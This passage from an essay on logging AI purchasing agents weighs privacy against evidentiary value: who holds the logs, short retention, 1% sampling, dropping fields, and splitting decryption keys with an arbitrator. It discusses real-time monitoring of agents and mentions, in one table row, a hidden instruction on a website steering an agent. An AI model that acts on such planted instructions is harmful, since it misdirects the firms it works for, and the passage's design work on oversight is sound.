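Whichever of these methods is used, someone must still decide how much an agent's log should contain. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for recording more, because managing the risks of agents requires information about who uses them, and where, why and how. They examine three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. For each, they describe versions that differ in how intrusive and how informative they are.

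Keeping complete records of what agents do could reduce privacy and concentrate power. A handful of cloud companies and model providers are in the best position to keep such records, and whoever keeps them can see how thousands of firms do business. The same objection applies to using a model provider or a message gateway as an independent check on the sourcing firm's log. If the provider also sold furniture, or advised a company that did, its copy of the shop's prompts would have commercial value beyond settling disputes.

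The simplest protection is to keep logs for only a short time. Nobody can steal or demand a log that no longer exists, and OpenAI's business customers with zero-retention agreements had nothing for the court to preserve. But a supplier may wait months or years before suing over an unpaid order. If the provider deletes its copy after 30 days, the firm's own log may be the only account of what the agent read.

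Sampling is a compromise that works for some purposes. If a regulator wants to know how often purchasing agents get quantities wrong, it could have firms keep full records of a random 1% of orders. With a sample of 10,000 from a million orders, if 2% of all orders contained a mistake, the estimate would usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the truth. But the full records of any particular order, such as the one for 500 chairs, would have a 99% chance of being gone. It also matters who draws the sample. The publishers in the ChatGPT case allege that OpenAI skewed the sample of 20 million chats by replacing millions of the ones they had asked for.

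Removing fields instead of whole records protects some people at little cost, but each field answers a question that somebody may later ask:

| Field removed | What this protects | What nobody could then settle |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | Staff emails and other private documents | Whether a hidden instruction on a website influenced the agent |
| Amount | The supplier's prices | Whether the order exceeded the £2,000 limit |
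| Person who approved the order | The employee's identity | Whether that person had the authority to approve it |
| Exact time | People's working hours | Whether the order came before or after a correction |

Nian and colleagues proved that an auditor can't apply a rule if the record lacks the fields the rule needs. A firm should therefore work out which disputes it expects before it decides what to leave out of its records.

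Some fields in an action record expose much more private information than others relative to their value as evidence. In the chair dispute, the signed instruction, order, correction and receipts would fit on a page, contain almost no personal data, and be enough to resolve most questions about who sent what and when. Firms can reasonably keep these for as long as anyone could sue. Full prompts are much longer and contain most of the private material, but they matter mainly when the parties need to know why the agent acted that way. Firms could delete prompts after a few months unless somebody has complained.

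Until then, the shop and the sourcing firm could encrypt the prompts and split the key between themselves and an arbitrator, so that any two of the three parts open the record. Neither firm alone could read the prompts or keep the arbitrator from seeing them. The employee whose back injury is mentioned in the email would hold no part of the key and would have to rely on the three of them to delete it on time.
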